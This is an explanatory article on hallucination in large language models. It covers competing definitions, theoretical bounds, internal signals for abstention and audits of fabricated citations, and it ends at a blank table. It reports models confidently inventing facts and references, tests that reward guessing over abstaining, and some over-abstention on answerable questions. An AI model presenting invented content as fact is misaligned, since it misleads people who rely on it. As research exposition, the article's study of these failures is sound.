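# Hallucination in generative models: fabricated citations, liability, and the safeguards of grounding, evaluation and human review

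## What counts as a hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is generated content that is presented as fact but is false or not supported by its stated source. The term applies mostly to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write text in reply to a request (the prompt). Examples include an invented date of birth, a reference to a court case that never took place, and a summary that reports a profit where the document reports a loss. These errors do the most damage when someone acts on the text without checking it, such as a lawyer who files it with a court. Researchers define the term in several ways, so an output that is a hallucination under one definition can be a correct answer under another.

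### How a language model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the more probable tokens (not always the most probable), adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop repeats until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product:

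p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. The probabilities come from training. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text, so that it gives high probability to the words that actually come next, and then train it further to answer questions usefully and with fewer errors.

The formula has no term for truth. Truth affects the output indirectly, because people write many true sentences. "The capital of France is" continues with "Paris" in so many documents that the probable word is also the correct one. An obscure fact may appear in the training text once or not at all, but the text still contains thousands of facts written in the same form. The model can then produce a reply with the right grammar, tone and kind of detail but the wrong content.

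Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a simple example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not fit the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain, for example. None of them abstained (declined to answer) or asked for context.

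Any one of these replies, read alone, seems to come from someone who knows the subject. When a person speaks fluently and in detail about an obscure subject, the fluency is some evidence of knowledge, since most people can't do this without having learned the subject. A language model's fluency isn't evidence of knowledge, because it comes from all the text the model trained on and can be applied to any topic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the *Nature* paper, gives a similar example. The researchers asked a model for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all in the requested format and all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

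### Agreement with the world and with the source

Factuality is agreement with the world. Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, so an answer that names Haruki Murakami is a factuality error. Faithfulness is agreement with the text the user or the software supplied. If an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations, a summary in which the company exceeded them is unfaithful, even if the company really did exceed them. Both examples come from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), by Liu, Gangal and colleagues.

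Researchers first used "hallucination" to describe output that was unfaithful to its source. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the original. In research on summaries, it came to mean any passage that the document did not support, even a true one. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ji and colleagues, gave the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". But people ask chatbots most of their questions without supplying a source, and the term widened to include fluent falsehoods about the world. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) lists the resulting definitions, paper by paper. Some require the output to be incorrect, while others require only that it be unfaithful to the input or add something the input lacks.

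A text can be unfaithful to its source by contradicting it, which researchers call an intrinsic hallucination, or by adding claims that can't be verified from it, which they call an extrinsic hallucination. The earnings summary above contradicts the article. If it had instead reported that the chief executive planned to resign, a reader with only the article could not have told whether that was true. Additions are harder to judge than contradictions because some are correct and even helpful. They are still serious in a summary of a medical record or witness statement, because the reader assumes that everything in the summary comes from the document.

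Some researchers would take factuality out of the definition. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or the text in the prompt. (They redefine "extrinsic" hallucination as inconsistency with the training data.) They argue that judging truth about the world requires an outside authority, and that people will not agree on one for disputed matters. They add that hallucination and factual error have different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain prevents invention but adds no knowledge, which fresh documents can supply.

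The argument about cures is a good one for developers, but the proposed definition is hard for everyone else to apply because people outside the company can seldom inspect the training data. Even Bang and colleagues have to work around this by drawing test questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. The two-part definition at the start of this section only requires checking a statement against the world or the source it cites, which a judge or a patient can do.

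Liu and colleagues try to reconcile the competing usages by making the assumptions behind each one explicit. Before judging an output, an evaluator must specify a reference world, which determines what counts as true; a view, which is the part of that world the model could see; and a conflict policy, which is the rule for which source prevails when two disagree. The evaluator then breaks the output into single claims and labels each one true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false.

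In their opening example, a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. That answer is a hallucination if the policy gives priority to the passage, but correct if it gives priority to the real world. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies the scheme in artificial settings such as chess, where software holds the complete reference world and can label claims without human judgment.

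The scheme is more lenient than the two-part definition about unknown claims. In another example, a model says the fictional country of Freedonia has a population of two million. Liu and colleagues label that claim unknown, so under their scheme it is not a hallucination. The two-part definition would count it as one if the model had attributed the figure to a document that does not contain it, because lack of support is enough under that definition.

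### Mistakes, lies, stale facts and fiction

Many bad outputs, such as misspellings, poor plans and ignored instructions, are not hallucinations, because they assert nothing false. Liu and colleagues describe a program that operates a web browser and is told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has a "Confirm Payment" button and a cancel button, but no "Submit" button. If the program reports that it is clicking "Submit", that is a hallucination, because it has asserted that a nonexistent button is there. If it identifies both buttons correctly but clicks the wrong one, that is a planning error.

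A test can mark a correct answer wrong. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, graded short answers by exact match against a list of accepted wordings, and they point out that a valid answer may be missing from the list.

A lie, on the usual philosophical account, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. Hallucination requires neither the belief nor the intention, so a court or a tester need not decide whether a language model has beliefs, a question on which philosophers disagree. Cases are borderline when a model's internal state registers uncertainty but its training has rewarded confident answers. Liu and colleagues call these incentive errors and say that their definition does not target them, while Kalai and colleagues treat the same incentives as central to why hallucinations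 persist. The formal test in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, however, depends only on the claims in the output, so it would still count such an error. This seems the better result, because a reader of the PGGB replies cannot tell which kind of failure produced them.

The definitions disagree more sharply about outdated answers. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 for the most recent Summer Olympics. It names Tokyo, although Paris has since held the Games. Bang and colleagues count this as a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. Under the two-part definition it is a hallucination, because it is false when the user reads it and includes no warning that it may be outdated. The same reply with the words "as of September 2023" would be true. The outdated answer still differs from the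 invented birthday, because it was once correct and newer information would fix it.

Definitions also differ on human errors that a model repeats. TruthfulQA, a well-known set of test questions, checks whether models reproduce popular misconceptions. Bang and colleagues don't count a statement as a hallucination if it has support somewhere in the training data, while the two-part definition counts it if it is false. The difference matters for detection because an invented detail tends to change when someone asks again, as the birthday did, and some checking methods rely on that. A misconception that is common in the training text comes out the same each time and, as Terven and colleagues note, can escape these methods.

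Every definition that includes the words "presented as fact" excludes fiction the user asked for. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its profile for generative AI (AI 600-1), notes that non-factual images, audio and video can be exactly what the user wants. The same is true when a novelist asks a chatbot for an imaginary court judgment. If somebody later pastes that judgment into a legal brief, that person, not the model, has presented it as fact.

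### The dispute over the name

The term comes from psychology, where a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there. In their survey, Ji and colleagues defend the term on the grounds that hallucinated text seems to be based on something real, just as a hallucination feels like a real perception. Critics object that a language model perceives nothing and so cannot misperceive. They also object that the term implies a temporary disturbance in a system that normally perceives accurately, when the model produces true and false answers by the same token-by-token procedure. Some add that the word lets a company blame the model for a fault in the company's own product.

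NIST, the US government's standards agency, uses "confabulation". Its profile defines this as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content", and includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context. In a footnote, NIST gives a reason for caution about the popular terms "hallucination" and "fabrication", which commenters had said attribute human characteristics to machines. But "confabulation" is also a psychological term, for when a person fills a gap in memory with invented material without wishing to deceive. Critics fault "hallucination" for implying that gap-filling happens only when the output is false, and "confabulation" implies the same. Some researchers already use "confabulation" more narrowly, for arbitrary wrong answers as opposed to systematic ones.

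In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow proposed the term "bullshit" instead of "hallucination", using Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. Soft bullshit requires only this indifference, while hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, and so produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions it cannot intend to convey truths, and any intentions it does have follow its design, which aims at convincing text. They think the choice of word has practical effects because "hallucination" suggests that the machine is misperceiving its sources and that better sources would fix the problem.

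The obvious objection is that Frankfurt was describing people with aims. The blog Ethical Psychology (2025) summarises a paper by the philosopher Daniel Tigard as arguing that the outputs may resemble bullshit, but the models lack a bullshitter's intentions. The concept of soft bullshit was designed to meet that objection, but it relies on a very thin notion of indifference. The Glasgow philosophers concede that a rock is also indifferent to truth, but reply that a rock does not produce text that looks like assertion.

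Their premise about design is also out of date, but only partly. Developers now add later training stages meant to reduce false statements, though Kalai and colleagues find that most popular tests still reward guessing.

For anyone who has to count errors or assign responsibility, the decisive problem with the Glasgow view is that it classes everything a chatbot writes as bullshit, including the parts that are true. They therefore cannot use the word to distinguish a real citation from an invented one. They can use "hallucination" for this, and Liu and colleagues are probably right that the term is too well established to ban. It works well enough as a label for a kind of output, provided nobody takes it as a theory of what happens inside the machine.

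### Hard cases

The two parts of the definition can give different answers about the same sentence, and most of the difficult cases arise there.

| Output | True of the world? | Supported by the source? | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true claim with a citation to a source that does not support it | Yes | No | Yes |
| A lucky guess with no source cited | Yes | No source to check | No |
| An accurate summary of a false document, worded as a report of the document | Yes, as a report | Yes | No |
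| The same false claim, restated as plain fact | No | Yes | Yes |
| A real case cited for something the court did not decide | No, as a statement about the case | No | Yes |

A true claim attached to a source that does not support it is misgrounded. The reader believes something true for a bad reason, and will discover this only by opening the source. Bang and colleagues describe a related case, in which a document in the prompt states that the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true but still a hallucination, because the user asked what the document contained.

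A lucky guess is harder to classify. A model that picks birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, and the same process produces both the correct date and the wrong ones. Bang and colleagues allow that content can be both factual and hallucinated, so their approach could count the correct guess as a hallucination. The two-part definition does not, because the statement is true and claims no source. This is a drawback of judging outputs without looking at how they were produced. A test that scores only accuracy has the same drawback and marks the guess as fully correct.

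When a source document contains an error, a sentence that repeats the error can still be accurate if it attributes the claim to the document. If a report gives the number of deaths as forty when the true number is four, "The report puts the number of deaths at forty" is accurate, but "Forty people died" is false. Chatbots that answer from retrieved documents often drop the attribution, which turns a faithful sentence into a factual error.

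When a model cites a real case for the wrong holding (the point of law that the court decided), the error is easy to miss because a database search will find the case. This is not a fabricated citation, which refers to a work that does not exist, but the decision still does not support the claim, and the statement about what the court held is false.

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination also depends on who classifies it. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks a chatbot how long the client has to answer an eviction notice. The chatbot replies "ten days" and cites a real appeal decision. Ten days is correct under the local statute, but the decision concerns something else. A benchmark (a standard test for models) that compares short answers with a key would score the reply as correct, while one that tests faithfulness to sources would score it as a hallucination. The tenant needed only the deadline,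 so the reply is useful to them, and they may never notice the citation. A judge who reads the citation in a brief would see a misstated authority and want to know what the lawyer did to check it.

An answer can also be faithful to its source but false. Suppose the lawyer supplies an old copy of the statute, and the chatbot correctly reads "fourteen days" from it. The answer passes the faithfulness benchmark, but the tenant misses the deadline and the court receives a false statement of law.

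Researchers who study readers use yet another definition. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), an experiment on how people perceive hallucinations, used three answers to each question: a genuine one, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. The researchers produced the false versions deliberately, to keep the topics constant, so they counted a text as a hallucination because of its content, even though no model had made an error in writing it.

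## Why language models produce false statements

Language models produce false statements partly because of pretraining, the first stage of their training. A model that fits its training text well gives high probability to true statements it has seen, but also some probability to false statements of the same kind. Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect that holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, so removing false text would reduce the problem but not solve it.

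### From judging statements to generating them

The proof treats generating valid text as at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text comes from a distribution p that gives errors no probability. After pretraining, the model has its own distribution over the same texts, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.

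Now consider a yes-or-no task called Is-It-Valid (IIV). Half the examples are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can attempt this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to label it an error otherwise. The share of wrong labels is err_IIV. Theorem 1 then states:

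err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of two comes from how the task mixes its examples. Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the task, and the classifier wrongly accepts one only if the model gave it a probability above 1/|E|. Each wrongly accepted text therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The rule can also wrongly reject valid texts. If the rejected texts make up 10% of the training distribution, they add 5 percentage points to err_IIV. A calibrated model also puts about 10% of its probability on texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for only a little of that, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors.

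The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid replies to a question divided by the number of wrong ones. A question about one person's birthday has two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.5%.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. The theorem requires much less, because δ compares the two shares at a single threshold. Even a model that has learned nothing about language can have δ = 0, for example if it gives every text the same probability.

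Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises a loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to training texts. If δ were large, training could still lower the loss, because multiplying the probability of every text above the threshold by some constant and rescaling the total to 1 would lower it. OpenAI plots reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after the later stage of reinforcement learning.

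If a model mislabels 20% of birthday statements and δ is 1%, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 38.5% (40 − 0.5 − 1). The causes of classifier errors, which statisticians have studied for decades, can therefore help explain why language models err. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but they cannot work out a birthday missing from their training text because birthdays follow no pattern.

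Some models also produce false statements because they are badly suited to a task. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It receives the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses the training data to estimate the error rate for facts without a pattern. Its method, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, estimates how often the next item from a source will be new by taking the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If many items have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet.

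Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a training set concern people whose birthdays appear only once in it. About 20% of further statements from the same source would then concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training set. A calibrated model still produces dates for these people, and nearly all of those dates are wrong, so the pretrained model should err on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The share of birthdays that appear once only indicates how many are missing. The predicted errors come from the missing birthdays, and a model may well reproduce a date that appears once.

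Kalai and Vempala's example of such a fact is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If half of all posts like this appear exactly once, about half of the similar posts that a calibrated model writes should be false. Their version had no prompts and no option to abstain. Kalai and colleagues added both, and their Theorem 3 gives this bound for birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%:

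err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, and N is the number of examples. The third term is a margin for chance that shrinks slowly as N grows. With sr at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion examples and 8% for a million, but the bound guarantees nothing for ten thousand. A matching result shows that some calibrated models have an error rate of at most about 20% when N is large, so the estimate is close to the lowest rate that calibration allows.

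Country capitals are at the other extreme. Nearly all appear many times in the training text, so sr is close to zero and the theorem predicts no errors. Models do rarely get them wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that simulations by Miao and Kearns also support the theory, because changing how much of the training set was novel changed the hallucination rate as predicted.

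### Why models invent references

References, like birthdays, seem to be arbitrary facts. A model easily learns their regular form, but no rule determines the particular combination of author, title, year and page number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. They gave three different titles from three universities, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. None gave the correct title, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, or the correct year, 2001.

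Kalai and Vempala conclude that facts seen only once in training do not explain fabricated references. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so a paper tends to appear on a CV, on a university page, in several indexes and in other papers' reference lists. If most references appear repeatedly, the theorem doesn't require a model to invent them. Kalai and colleagues repeat this argument in 2026 and suggest that the cause lies in the model. A neural network has to store titles along with everything else it learns, and it does so less reliably than a database would.

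This explanation probably works better for well-known papers than for obscure court decisions, some of which may appear in very few documents. Both papers base their arguments on how publishing works, not on counts of references in training data, so the share of references that appear only once is unknown. A database built from the training text would be enough for facts that the model stored badly, but facts missing from that text require a new source.

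A prompt can also lead a model to produce a false statement if it has no true answer. Kalai and Vempala imagine a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which no true list can complete. A lawyer makes the same kind of request by asking for a decision that supports a point no court has accepted. Because citations follow a regular format, the model can easily make one up.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

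Some researchers think hallucination is inevitable. Several papers have that conclusion in the title, including *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). The title of Kalai and Vempala's paper also suggests it, but they warn readers not to draw that conclusion from their result.

The simplest counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate is a program made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and work out 3 + 8, and it never hallucinates because it answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. Theorem 1 still holds for it, but δ, which measures miscalibration, is large because the program says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text. A model can therefore avoid errors by giving up calibration, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes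 that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained.

The bounds also rest on simplifying assumptions. They assume that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. Theorem 3 also assumes that the correct answers are random and unrelated to each other, and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to raise the error rate, since training text contains falsehoods and users ask unusual questions. This is plausible for base models, but in a finished chatbot, later training may have made δ large, and then the theorem guarantees very little. Kalai and colleagues explain why finished chatbots still hallucinate by pointing to tests that reward guessing.

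Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent false statements. They measure a model's "innovation rate", the probability that it produces a statement absent from its training data. If true statements are rare among all possible ones, and nothing in the data distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, nearly all of this new output is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. For example, if at most one unseen statement in a million can be true, there is a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of the new output is false. More training data doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

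The weak point is the assumption that unseen truths look just like unseen falsehoods. This is reasonable for birthdays but wrong for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can add two numbers it has never seen together. Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very simple models, trained on 2,350 short customer reviews. People and language models judged only whether each generated text could be a review, not whether it was true. The share that failed closely tracked the innovation rate.

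*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) describes a limit on what abstention can achieve. Results from the 1930s by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing imply that a computer program that must answer yes or no to every question in a rich enough part of mathematics will get some wrong. A program that may abstain can avoid every error, but only by leaving some questions unanswered. No program that always finishes can correctly judge every statement that a standard formal theory of arithmetic can prove or disprove, even if it may abstain on all others. The limit doesn't apply to simpler fields, such as arithmetic with addition only. It also has little bearing on the question of whether a court case exists, which anyone can settle by looking the case up.

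The practical objection to abstention is that the model also gives fewer correct answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to choose, it got 63.7% right and 36.3% wrong. When the researchers added an option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Wrong answers fell by 23 percentage points, but right answers fell by 34. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

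So a language model can in principle avoid hallucination by leaving some questions unanswered. It can leave fewer unanswered if it can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

### Evidence from inside models

Researchers can look for such a signal in a model's internal activity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns of activity that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's, as one it can recall facts about. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

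In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more readable copy of part of the model from 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influence one another and checked the results by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

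*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that the model it studied declines to answer by default when a name is unfamiliar. "Known entity" features, which respond to a name like Michael Jordan, switch this default off. The process can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. The paper's example is the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal, so the model may answer without knowing the fact. This would explain false statements about real people and invented papers attributed to real authors.

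The evidence comes from selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and present the results as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how often it operates. The signal also responds to things other than knowledge. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking the model to play a child strengthened its "I don't know" features on a question it could normally answer.

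Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed ordinary questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that lacks the necessary information. They took each model's scores just before it wrote its first token, and compared the highest score for a token that would begin an answer with the highest score for one that would begin an abstention. The larger score predicted whether the model went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The gap between the scores was usually wider for answerable questions, so the scores partly reflected whether a question could be answered. But the answer score was still higher for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

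A median of 5.2% of each model's components controlled whether it answered or abstained. Components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the abstaining components by up to three times, the models answered about a third fewer of the unanswerable questions, but they also declined 41.5% of the answerable ones, up from 32.0%. Even a thousandfold amplification did not stop all the unsupported answers.

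However, removing the components that favour answering made the models answer more often, because these components also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small separate program that read the circuit's activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did. It also cut wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The models therefore contain information that they don't fully use. But the study covers only questions that can't be answered, so it doesn't address wrong answers to questions that can be, such as what Kalai's dissertation is called.

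Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave to four answer options, before it was allowed to abstain. This confidence predicted whether it later abstained about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and each 10-point rise in confidence made abstaining about 12 points less likely.

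To test whether a model's confidence affects how often it abstains, researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity on 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones. They then added this difference to the model's middle layers, or subtracted it, while the model worked through 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without any adjustment, 66.5% with the strongest adjustment towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest adjustment towards high confidence. About 67% of the effect came through a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answer options, and 26% through a change in how much confidence the model needed before it would answer.

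This is good evidence that confidence affects whether a model abstains, at least in multiple-choice tests where the prompt encourages abstaining. Models differ in how readily they abstain, and the researchers left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

A language model can be confident and wrong, so a model that abstains when its confidence is low will still give some wrong answers. In Gemma 3 27B, the internal activity just before an answer only modestly separated correct answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

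## Fabricated citations and how common they are

Researchers can count false references more easily than most hallucinations, because each reference names a particular work and gives details anyone can look up. The rates they report still range from under 1% to over 90%, largely because some researchers asked a model for references and checked the raw output, while others checked papers that people had already edited, reviewed and published. Researchers also disagree about which errors to count.

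### Ways a reference can be false

| What is wrong | How to check it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | Search for the title in several catalogues | The title |
| The work is real, but the authors, year or other details are wrong | Compare each detail with the publisher's record | The record |
| The work is real, but the quotation is invented | Search the work for the quoted words | The full text |
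| The work is real, but does not support the claim (misgrounding) | Read the work and compare it with the claim | The full text and knowledge of the subject |

Checking whether a cited work exists is the easiest test because the answer is yes or no and requires no knowledge of the subject, so software can run it millions of times. Misgrounding is the hardest fault to check for, since two experts who have read the same work may disagree about whether it supports a claim. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe misgrounding as more common than fabrication, so counts of nonexistent works leave out much of the problem in both science and court filings.

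A fabricated reference often has real parts. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a method of ranking customers. The model returned "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal and page numbers. The paper does not exist, but some of the authors' names, the start of the title and the journal came from different real publications. A reader who recognised a name or looked up only the journal would have found nothing wrong.

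A work may exist even if a search fails to find it. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to check 2.2 million references in computer science papers, and it could not match 2,530 of them. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for these by hand. They found that 1,301 were valid and 490 pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Only 739 were wrong, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had incorrect details.

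A search can also return an article that doesn't exist, because Google Scholar creates some entries from other papers' reference lists alone. One 2024 security paper cited an article on detecting tampered computer chips that has such an entry but is not in the journal's archive.

### What models produce when asked for references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026). *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli, 2024) reported rates of 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard. It used a different definition, counting a reference as hallucinated if at least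 two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. They asked each one for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 fields of computer science. Their software searched for every title in academic databases and then on the open web, and marked a reference invalid if it found no title at least 90% similar. It marked 50.3% of the 331,809 references invalid. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate, 14.23%, and Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B had the highest, 94.93%. The rate was 21.84% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.92% for GPT-5. The researchers manually checked 400 of the references marked invalid and confirmed that 98% were.

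The rates also varied by subject and date. On average, 28.8% of references were invalid in computation and language, compared with 80.2% in digital libraries. The invalid share was 27.6% among references that the models dated to 2000 and 98.75% among those dated to 2025, probably because few papers from 2025 were in the training data. The prompt also required a fixed number of references, so a model that could recall only 12 had to invent another 18 or return too few. Xu and colleagues therefore treat these rates as a controlled comparison between models, not as an estimate for ordinary use.

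Naser's audit of ten models across four fields found hallucinated reference rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are probably too high. Naser's software scored how well each reference matched a real work, from 0 to 100, and counted every reference below 80 as hallucinated. But 58.3% of the references counted as hallucinated scored from 65 to 79, and 71 of the 75 references checked in that range were real. With the threshold at 65, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%.

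Naser also found that invented references vary, as the invented birthdays did. A title matched a real work 16.5% of the time when only one model gave it, and 95.6% of the time when three or more did.

Niimi's results help explain why models get references wrong. Of 100 computer science references from GPT-4.1, 15 were completely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 named no known paper. The details were more accurate for papers with more citations, and GPT-4.1 reproduced them almost word for word for papers with more than about 1,200. This fits Kalai and colleagues' suggestion that models store references unreliably, since GPT-4.1 got details wrong even for papers with dozens of citations. However, the sample is small, and citation counts only roughly indicate how often a paper appears in training data.

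The most recent of these tests, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers models released between March 2023 and May 2026. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title the model gave was in none of the four indexes they searched. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The test was probably harder than an ordinary request, because in 50 of the passages the missing reference had itself been fabricated, so the models had no real paper to recall and had to find another suitable one.

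When the models identified a real paper and gave a working identifier, they usually got the journal and year right, but the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, typically the first author was right and the model had invented the others.

Models rank differently depending on whether the fabrication rate is calculated over all responses or only those that give a reference. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate over all responses, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of them. When it gave one, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always gave a reference, and fabricated 13.0%. An author would prefer Opus to keep the number of false references low, but Sonnet if each reference needs to be reliable.

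None of the models in that test could search the web. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested three models that could. They gave the models the title and first author of a real paper and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a standard format for references. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct. Most errors were omissions, and the models invented only 1.8% of the details. Since the prompt supplied the title, this test doesn't measure how often models with web search invent whole works.

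The newest models may have largely stopped fabricating citations. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study in which they produced almost no references to nonexistent works. A late November headline in *Weekend reads* (2026), published by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn papers, suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". But many authors use older or cheaper models, and papers take months to reach print, so false references will probably keep appearing in journals for some time.

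### An audit of 111 million references

Tests of raw model output reveal little about published papers, because authors correct or delete some of what a model gives them. To measure how many fabricated citations remain, Zhao and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University and the University of California, Berkeley, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Three of the archives hold preprints and working papers, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, and the fourth holds journal articles.

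| Archive | Main subjects | References checked | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
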